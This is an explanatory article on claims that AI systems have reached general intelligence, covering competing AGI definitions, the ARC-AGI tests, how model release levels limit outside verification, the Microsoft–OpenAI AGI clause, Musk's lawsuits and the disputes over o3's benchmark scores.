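# Claims that an AI system has reached general intelligence: how they are received, and what difference a model's release makes

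## What counts as general intelligence, and who can test a model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with roughly human breadth and level of ability. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. For years only a small circle of researchers used it. More recently, companies, executives and scholars have said several times that a particular system has reached AGI or come close to it. The most prominent case followed OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the release,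 pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

Disputes over whether an AI system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) depend on what the speaker means by AGI and on who, apart from the developer, can test the system. Outsiders can't verify even a precise claim about a model the company keeps internal. If anyone can download the model, testing it still won't settle the claim unless its terms have been defined.

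### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system that only equals human workers does not meet this definition, nor does one that needs a person to steer each step. The charter does not list these jobs or specify a test. OpenAI published new principles in 2026, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as less about a future AGI and more about present problems.

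*Position: Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), rates AI systems on generality, the range of tasks they can handle, and performance, how well they do those tasks compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system at or above the 50th percentile of those adults on most cognitive tasks is a "Competent AGI". At the 90th percentile it is "Expert", at the 99th it is "Exceptional", and if it outperforms everybody it is a superintelligence. A system doesn't have to do physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills. Musser's Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates why the two scales need separating: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

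Morris and colleagues think their Competent level fits most earlier definitions of AGI, but they put OpenAI's threshold nearer to Exceptional, so two people who both say "AGI" can mean systems two levels apart. They also object to using money as the measure, because artistic creativity or emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and a system earns nothing until somebody deploys it, which law or custom may prevent. They would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. On that view, an unreleased model could already be AGI, although outsiders would have no way to tell.

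The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, defines AGI by a system's ability to learn instead of its skill. Under the definition in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the system must be able to learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the economic definition because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at nearly any task, and that skill is poor evidence of how the system would cope with a problem its makers did not foresee.

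A fourth definition comes from psychology. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They work from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results, and arrive at ten domains:

- general knowledge
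- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. In 2025 GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring human-level ability and that their score does not predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that their definition leaves open whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it, whereas the charter requires autonomy.

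The choice of people to compare a system with matters as much as the choice of tasks. A system that drafts contracts better than the median adult may still be far worse than the median lawyer, and Morris and colleagues would compare it with people who have the skill. Three years later, Burnell and colleagues, writing for the same company, proposed comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They would place a system on the human distribution for each of ten faculties, using unpublished questions and having an independent party audit the results.

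A company could announce AGI and its critics could deny it even if both sides agreed on everything the system can do, because they could be using different definitions. Suppose a company builds an office system that works unsupervised and does bookkeeping, programming, contract drafting and most other paid work better than people do. It learned these trades from an enormous number of examples. It retains nothing from one job to the next, and it needs ten times as many moves as a person when it meets a simple game without instructions. The system is AGI under OpenAI's charter. It is not AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because a zero for long-term memory storage caps its score at 90%. It also fails the ARC Prize definition, because it learns new skills much less efficiently than people do. Assessors using the "Levels of AGI" scales could reach different answers. The system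 outdoes most skilled adults at most tasks, but Morris and colleagues call learning new skills a prerequisite for generality, and they don't specify which tasks a system must pass.

### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC Prize has turned its definition into a series of tests, ARC-AGI, whose scores are used in several of the claims. Chollet published the first version in 2019. According to ARC Prize, each task shows three to five pairs of coloured grids, then a single grid whose pair is missing. A rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with red, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and produce the missing grid. The tasks use what ARC Prize calls core knowledge, such as the notion of an object or simple geometry, and involve no language, so wide reading should give no advantage.

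ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format as the first version, but its tasks need several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 in the first version. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, is a set of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few possible actions and no instructions, and must work out what counts as winning. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation considers the game only if at least two of them finish every level.

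ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the number of moves. If a fairly good human player needs *h* moves for a level and the AI system needs *a*, the system's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², with a limit on the extra credit for beating the human. A system that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error, which suits a definition based on efficiency. Later levels, where players must combine what they learned in earlier ones, count for more. When the foundation released the test, the best commercial model scored 0.50%.

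Published questions end up in training data, and ARC Prize has evidence that this happened with earlier versions of its test. When Google's Gemini 3 was tested, its written reasoning used the number code that ARC files assign to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has only 25 public games, against 55 in a semi-private set and 55 in a fully private one. Testers use the semi-private set for commercial models, and have to send the questions to the developer's servers if the model runs there. ARC Prize requires developers to retain none of the data but concedes in its testing policy that some may leak over time, so it calls the set "semi-private". The fully private games are for ARC Prize's competition, and very few partners ever receive them. Scores on the public games are a poor substitute for scores on either hidden set. ARC Prize describes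 the public games as easier than the hidden ones in its paper, but as harder than the semi-private set in its current policy.

A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model in a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the harness that raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record of play passed 175,000 characters it dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead of cutting it. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but it uses both settings in its own products, and they contain no hints about the games.

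ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried such harnesses on others. With one harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the high score was due to the people who had written the harness, which is why ARC Prize chose its bare setup. That objection is weaker for general memory settings, and ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward, and its Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory functions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including tools, because that is what people use. They admit the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when somebody improves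 the software around it.

By the foundation's own standards, even a perfect score would not settle whether a system has reached AGI. The foundation designs each version of the test to expose a remaining gap between machines and people, and replaces it when that gap closes. R&D World reported that the foundation was cautious about ARC-AGI-3 in particular because its games are bounded and deterministic, and much of what people deal with is neither.

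### What each degree of release lets outsiders check

Whether anyone else can run such a test depends on how the developer releases the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, programming interface (API), downloadable and fully open. Most AGI claims involve one of four situations. An internal-only model is one that the developer uses but doesn't offer to anyone outside. In a limited preview, the developer selects early customers or testers. With hosted access, people use the model through an app or an API, while the developer keeps the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

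| What an outsider can do | Internal-only | Limited preview | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a test | No | Selected testers, while access lasts | Yes, while the developer offers the model | Yes |
| Choose the questions | No | Selected testers | Yes, within usage limits and filters | Yes |
| Inspect the internals | No | Only by special agreement | Very little; some services return word probabilities | Yes, but not the training data |
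| Modify the model | No | Only by special agreement | Only through tuning services that the developer sells | Yes |
| Be sure the version stays the same | No | No | No | Yes, on the outsider's own hardware |

When a model is internal-only, outsiders see only what its developer chooses to show. Solaiman mentions closed image generators whose makers released pictures of animals and human silhouettes, which gave little idea of the systems' range or biases. Outsiders can check some results, such as mathematical proofs, without access to the model. But AGI is a claim about breadth, and a few successes chosen by the developer are weak evidence of breadth when outsiders can't see the failures.

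In a limited preview, outsiders can test a model, but the developer sets the terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers looking for dangerous abilities, who face the same problem, usually get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a safety group, and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes access as being at the developer's discretion. The preview model may also differ from the one later released. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the released versions of OpenAI's o3 scored lower than the preview. Results may also be published late or not at all, because ARC Prize promises to publish an unreleased model's results within 30 days of its public release, which sets no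 deadline if the model is never released.

Hosted access is a large improvement because sceptics can ask their own questions and compare results. They still see only inputs and outputs, which auditors call black-box access. According to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, this lets testers run test sets, write attacks by hand and do some automated searches for failures. Studying the model's internal workings requires access to its weights and activations, the values the network computes as it runs. Further training, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, requires the right to alter the model. Black-box testers also cannot separate the model from the filters and tools around it, so they may not know if a safety filter caused a wrong answer or a program running behind the API supplied a right one. The ARC-AGI-3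 paper concedes that it cannot rule out hidden programs of this kind.

Users of a hosted model also cannot easily tell whether they are getting the same model each time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined ways to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. The classifiers they trained to distinguish the outputs of full models from those of compressed copies did no better than chance. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family and maker. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Detection has since improved. The method in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) can detect a provider that diverts 10% of requests, using a few hundred queries that cost cents in total, and it met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services in the trial. Such methods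 generally need a trusted copy of the real model to compare against. When only the developer holds a model's weights, the only reference copy belongs to the company being checked.

Open weights remove that dependence. A tester with a downloaded copy can rerun an experiment years later on identical weights, alter the model, examine its internals, and try secret questions without sending them to anyone. Charnock and colleagues stress that such stable access helps replication and guards against developers who publish only their best runs. But large models need hardware that few people own, so many testers rent a hosted copy and face the substitution problem again. ARC Prize, for example, tests an open model through another provider when the model's maker offers no API.

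Testers also cannot tell from the weights alone whether a model was trained on the test questions or close imitations of them. They need access to the training data and records, which Casper and colleagues class as "outside-the-box" access. A developer can publish a model's weights and keep this data secret, or open its records to an auditor without releasing anything.

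## GPT-4: a research paper, a contract and a lawsuit

In March 2023 Microsoft researchers published a paper suggesting that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, could count as an early version of AGI. Microsoft had a financial interest in the question, because it held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models that OpenAI had said would expire once it achieved AGI. Within a year Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since started a rival company, cited the paper in court as evidence that Microsoft had no right to GPT-4. This was the first time the AGI label had legal and financial consequences.

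### The "Sparks" paper

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues, describes experiments on an early, text-only version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. The researchers did not know what was in the model's training data and assumed it might include every published benchmark, so they made up tasks the model was unlikely to have seen. For instance, they asked it to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in scientific papers. Other tasks came from coding, medicine, law and psychology.

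The researchers often gave the same task to ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model, and compared the answers. In one comparison that Musk quoted in his *Complaint* (2024), GPT-4 solved a mathematical problem with a sound argument, while ChatGPT made an error that, in a person, would have shown a failure to understand function inversion. The researchers judged GPT-4 "strikingly close to human-level performance" across these fields and concluded that it could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

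The researchers also described GPT-4's limitations. It invented facts and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. It produced its answer one piece at a time and couldn't go back to revise it, so it did badly on problems that require planning the answer in advance. It had no long-term memory and didn't learn from its conversations, which was still true of GPT-5 two years later. The researchers added that they did not mean GPT-4 could do everything a person can.

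Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could repeat the experiments. The researchers had what amounted to a limited preview, and their employer had invested billions in OpenAI. The public version of GPT-4 had undergone further training, much of it to make the model refuse harmful requests, and this changed its answers. Bubeck said in a later talk that the unicorns got worse as the safety training went on. Unicorns drawn by the public model could therefore neither confirm nor refute the paper's findings. OpenAI also kept the model's design and training data secret, so outsiders could not check whether the new tasks really were new to the model.

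Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that other scientists could not properly test the paper's main claim without knowing the training data. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity.

Bubeck and his colleagues had answered part of this criticism in advance. They acknowledged in the paper that their method was subjective and informal and might not meet rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. But they argued that ordinary benchmarks were of little use for a model that might have memorised them, and they offered their approach as a first step. The risk of memorisation is a good reason to write new questions, but doing so doesn't help readers who want to know how often GPT-4 failed at comparable ones, or who want to test the same model with the same questions.

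### The AGI clause

The contract goes back to 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, with $1 billion. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. In 2020, according to Fortune (2024), Microsoft signed an agreement that gave it exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), follows the wording from the 2019 announcement through each later one.

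Accounts differ on what Microsoft would lose if a system were found to be AGI. Willison describes a clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, which could include models it was already selling. Musk's lawyers said the licence had never covered AGI. On their reading, Microsoft would keep GPT-3 and lose only the systems that qualified as AGI.

According to Musk's complaint, that finding was up to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and Microsoft had no say in it. The arrangement suited a charity that wanted to prevent one investor from controlling AGI. It was also awkward, because OpenAI stood to regain control of its technology by announcing that it had achieved AGI, and the charter defined AGI so loosely that OpenAI had wide discretion over when to do so.

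The companies later agreed to define AGI by profits. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information, quoted by Willison, reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That total was about $100 billion.

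This makes sense as a commercial term. Disputes about a profit forecast are easier to resolve than disputes about the nature of intelligence, and Microsoft would not lose its licence before OpenAI had the means to pay it in full. But it is a strange definition of AGI. A system with one narrow but extremely lucrative skill would qualify, while competition could keep prices too low for a system with the full range of human abilities to qualify. Morris and colleagues had objected to money as a measure for similar reasons. The wording also leaves room for dispute because it refers to the ability to generate profits, which somebody would have had to judge before the money arrived.

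In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. Under the main terms, which Microsoft (2025) published, any declaration of AGI would still come from OpenAI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. This protected Microsoft against a declaration made for commercial advantage. In its announcement, Microsoft did not say who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or what definition of AGI they would apply.

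The same agreement greatly reduced what Microsoft stood to lose from AGI. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. A verified declaration of AGI would make that licence non-exclusive and end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if these had not already expired in 2030. The research rights covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use, so Microsoft had a claim to systems unavailable to other outsiders. Even after AGI, Microsoft would keep its rights to model architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models. It also owned roughly 27% of the new corporation, so it would recover part of its loss as a shareholder.

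Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, limits on computing power would apply to its models. The company said these limits were far above what developers then used to train leading models.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that the companies had rewritten the agreement again. Microsoft's licence would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

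| Microsoft's position | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Until AGI | None |
| Rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
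| Cloud services | OpenAI's API only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Azure normally gets products first, but OpenAI can use any cloud |

The April announcement does not contain the term AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was gone, and the AI news site The Decoder also reported this. Greg Brockman confirmed it in September at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange from a report in The New Stack.

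The September statements about Astra therefore had no effect on the contract. Microsoft's licence covers the model whether or not it is AGI, and OpenAI's payments continue on the same schedule. Brockman's remarks would probably have changed nothing under the October 2025 terms either, because he was giving an opinion and no panel had verified a declaration. But while those terms applied, a formal declaration could have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and revenue share, which gave OpenAI's executives a reason to be careful with the word. They no longer had that reason by September, and Siegler thought that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI lost nothing by using it.

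### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

Musk sued OpenAI, Brockman and Sam Altman, its chief executive, in a California state court on 29 February 2024, when the licence still depended on AGI. He had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, and he said he had done so on the strength of what he called the Founding Agreement. His argument about GPT-4 had four steps:

1. OpenAI's founders had promised him a nonprofit that would develop AGI for the benefit of humanity and publish its technology unless safety required otherwise.
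2. OpenAI had licensed only its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft.
3. GPT-4 was AGI.
4. GPT-4 therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence, and OpenAI had to make it available to the public.

Under this theory, who could use the model would have depended on whether it counted as AGI. If a court had accepted all four steps, OpenAI would have had to open up a system it sold only as a hosted service. Musk complained that OpenAI had published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but nothing about GPT-4's internal design, only press releases boasting about its performance.

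For the third step, Musk's lawyers described AGI as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". They cited GPT-4's exam results, which put it at the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. It had also scored 77% on an advanced exam for sommeliers. They then presented the "Sparks" paper as an admission by Microsoft's own scientists.

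The evidence fell well short of the conclusion. The lawyers quoted the words "yet still incomplete" but treated GPT-4 as having reached the threshold anyway. They called it superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", a lower bar than the "most" in OpenAI's charter. Passing the bar exam is weak evidence that a model can run a legal case unsupervised. The Decoder objected at the time that GPT-4 did poorly on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require reasoning, browsing and tool use. GAIA's makers had reported that people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%.

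Musk's case also faced a legal difficulty, because a court deciding what the licence covered would have looked first at what OpenAI and Microsoft meant by AGI, and Musk was not a party to their contract. His lawyers offered a general description of AGI. The $100 billion definition did not become public until ten months after he sued, and nothing in his complaint suggests that GPT-4 could earn that much. But his lawyers relied on the 2020 licence, and The Information's report concerned a 2023 agreement, so it is unclear which wording a judge would have applied to GPT-4.

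Musk's lawyers wanted a judge to decide because they no longer trusted the board. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The lawyers alleged that Altman and Microsoft had picked the replacements, who lacked the expertise to recognise AGI and had every reason not to. Microsoft would keep its licence for as long as the board put off the finding, and AGI, they wrote, would "always be a day away". Much of this was speculation, and the lawyers made several of the central allegations "on information and belief", a phrase for claims that a party believes but cannot vouch for first-hand. But they had identified a real weakness in the contract, which left a judgement with a great deal of money at stake to one interested party. The expert panel of October 2025 was a partial remedy.

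The lawyers also asked the court to rule on Q*, a system that OpenAI was reportedly developing. According to Reuters, several employees had written a letter warning of its power. The lawyers admitted that it was not clear what Q* was, but they still wanted a declaration that it was AGI. The judge could at least have heard from experts who had used the public version of GPT-4, whereas any evidence about Q* would have had to come from OpenAI's own records and staff.

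OpenAI replied within a week with its *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), a request for one judge to manage the whole case. Its lawyers called the Founding Agreement a fiction and wrote that the documents Musk cited, a certificate of incorporation and a few emails, contained no promise to him. They dealt with AGI in a parenthesis, writing that Musk wanted a ruling that OpenAI's technology had intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human "(when it does not)".

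OpenAI's lawyers gave no evidence for the denial, and a procedural filing did not require any. They predicted that expert witnesses would dispute the technical facts, and they warned that Musk, as a competitor, would use the suit to get at OpenAI's confidential records and technology. A lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can force a developer to disclose its records, although a court can restrict who reads them. The denial also protected Microsoft's licence. OpenAI was telling investors and the public that it was building AGI, and it had a strong commercial reason to say that it had not built it yet.

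### The second suit and the trial

Musk did not pursue the state case to a trial. On 5 August 2024 he filed a new, longer complaint in federal court (Musk 2024), adding claims such as false advertising and unjust enrichment. It also broadened the AGI argument. In the first suit Musk had asked for a ruling on AGI as one of several remedies for the broken promises. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, a reprint of part of the new complaint, shows that he now invoked the Declaratory Judgment Act, a federal law that lets a court settle the parties' rights in a dispute. He asked the court to declare that GPT-4, its successors GPT-4T and GPT-4o, and OpenAI's other next-generation language models were AGI and lay outside the licence. He also questioned whether the licence was valid at all. OpenAI continued to deny that any of these models was AGI.

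Extending the claim to later models kept it up to date, since OpenAI was already replacing GPT-4. It also made the question harder to answer, because a court would have had to assess several systems with different abilities, including some that did not exist when Musk filed.

By the time the case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, the dispute was over Musk's accusation that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business behind his back. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had come with no conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. After a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle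 with Elon Musk* (2026).

Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not reach the merits. The Decoder (2026) published the verdict form, on which the jurors had answered only questions about the time limit. If they had found that Musk sued in time, they still would not have considered AGI. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the next questions would have been whether OpenAI's co-founders had misused his donations and broken their promises to him.

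No reported ruling in either suit defines AGI or decides whether GPT-4 had reached it, so the verdict supports neither Musk's claim nor OpenAI's denial. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. If he won, GPT-4's status would matter less than it did in 2024, because OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement about three weeks before the verdict. A court could still have to consider whether Microsoft had the right to sell GPT-4 in 2023, but Microsoft's current licence no longer depends on the answer.

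## OpenAI's o3: scores from a model not yet released

OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model than GPT-4, on 20 December 2024. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In December OpenAI opened it only to outside researchers who wanted to test its safety, according to Willison's notes on the livestream. The public could not use it until 16 April 2025.

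For those four months, people who wanted to know how close o3 came to AGI relied mainly on its scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of ARC Prize's puzzle test, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. ARC Prize later called the version that produced its December results o3-preview, to distinguish it from the o3 that OpenAI released.

### The December scores

ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-1 test itself. According to its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the test used 100 semi-private tasks and, at OpenAI's direction, two settings. In the lower-compute setting, o3-preview made six separate attempts at each task and scored 75.7%. In the higher-compute setting, it made 1,024 attempts at each task, used about 172 times as much computing power and scored 87.5%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%.

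ARC Prize currently estimates that the cheaper run cost $2,680, or about $27 a task, and the expensive run cost $456,000, or $4,560 a task. The extra 11.8 percentage points cost about $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle solved, since the set has 100 tasks. In the cheaper run, o3-preview cost about $35 per puzzle solved. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task.

These dollar amounts are uncertain because o3 had no price in December 2024. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that ARC Prize at first gave no cost for the expensive setting. In March 2025 ARC Prize adopted the prices of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Its co-founder Mike Knoop called this "still a proxy" in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article. Since December 2025 ARC Prize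 has used the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The ratio between the two runs' costs is more reliable than either dollar amount. o3-preview used 33.5 million tokens in the cheaper run and 5.7 billion in the expensive one, so the expensive run cost about 170 times as much at any price per token.

OpenAI ran the mathematics test, FrontierMath, itself. The research institute Epoch AI had introduced the test in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives o3's announced score as 25.2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said on the livestream that every other model available scored below 2%. He said o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning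 that OpenAI had let it use a lot of computing power on each question. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, another TechCrunch reprint, notes that the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score of about 10%.

### Whether the scores meant AGI

OpenAI did not declare that o3 was AGI, but Altman encouraged speculation in early January 2025 by posting a six-word story: "Near the singularity; unclear which side." On 20 January he complained that Twitter hype was "out of control again" and wrote that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it". Meyer (2025) contrasted the two posts in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still included the AGI clause when Altman wrote the denial.

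ARC Prize also declined to call o3 AGI, although it stood to gain from a dramatic reading of its own test. François Chollet, who wrote the foundation's December report, called the result a genuine breakthrough but said, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet". Even in the expensive setting, o3-preview failed about 9% of the 400 public evaluation tasks, which people find straightforward. Chollet also expected o3 to score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, where he thought a smart person would score above 95% without training. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

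Chollet said he could only speculate about why o3 did so much better than earlier models, because OpenAI had not explained how it worked. He thought an ordinary language model stores millions of small procedures and retrieves whichever one fits the prompt, so it fails when none fits. He suggested that o3 combined procedures in new ways by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model evaluating which were promising. Such a search would explain why o3 used so many tokens.

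Other results from the same test weaken the score as evidence of general intelligence. Chollet reported that a large ensemble of programs that were cheap to run, entered in a public competition on the website Kaggle, could score 81% on ARC Prize's private set. That set differs from the semi-private one, so the comparison is inexact. Still, programs built to solve these puzzles had done about as well as o3-preview in its cheaper setting, and nobody had reason to think those programs were generally intelligent.

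OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC training tasks. The rules allowed this, and o3-preview could not simply recall the answers to the semi-private tasks, which were different puzzles. But practice on similar puzzles may have helped it on a test meant to measure how a system handles unfamiliar problems. In December, ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without this training and could not say how much it mattered. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, called the result "a very impressive leap in performance" in the New Scientist report *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*. He added that nobody could judge the result's full significance without knowing how o3 worked and whether it had practised, and that researchers would have to wait for an open-source replication.

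A correct answer also does not show how a model found it. Ten months later, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* whether models that do well on such puzzles use the abstractions the puzzle makers intended. A model might instead find an accidental feature of the grids that gives the right result.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

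OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath, but few people knew this before it announced o3. Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support on the day of the announcement, in a new version of its paper. In January 2025 one of Epoch AI's contractors objected on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email about the problems or work on them in online editors. Many had taken these precautions without knowing that OpenAI was the sponsor.

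Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He said until around the o3 launch, the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to much of it. He wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder because the mathematicians deserved to know who might see their work.

Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would get those problems but not their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the benchmark, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anybody else. Epoch AI also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from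 telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

Critics suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to. One of the mathematicians replied that even a written promise would not reassure him much, since he did not see how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept it. Other commenters pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on the problems. If it scores each experimental version on the benchmark and keeps the changes that raise the score, it gradually fits the model to the test. OpenAI could do this as often as it liked, and its rivals had no copy of the problems.

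OpenAI said little to defend itself. According to Besiroglu, some of its employees had publicly called FrontierMath a "strongly held out" test. Fortune asked the company whether it had used its access to the test when training o3, and had received no answer when Meyer's article appeared on 21 January. Gary Marcus, who had also criticised the "Sparks" paper, told the magazine that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" and that OpenAI had designed it to make itself look closer to AGI than it was.

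Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was legitimate and that the company had no incentive to lie about its internal results. But he said Epoch AI had not verified the score and could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen. He promised this test would be "airtight", as Roger Montti reported in Search Engine Journal.

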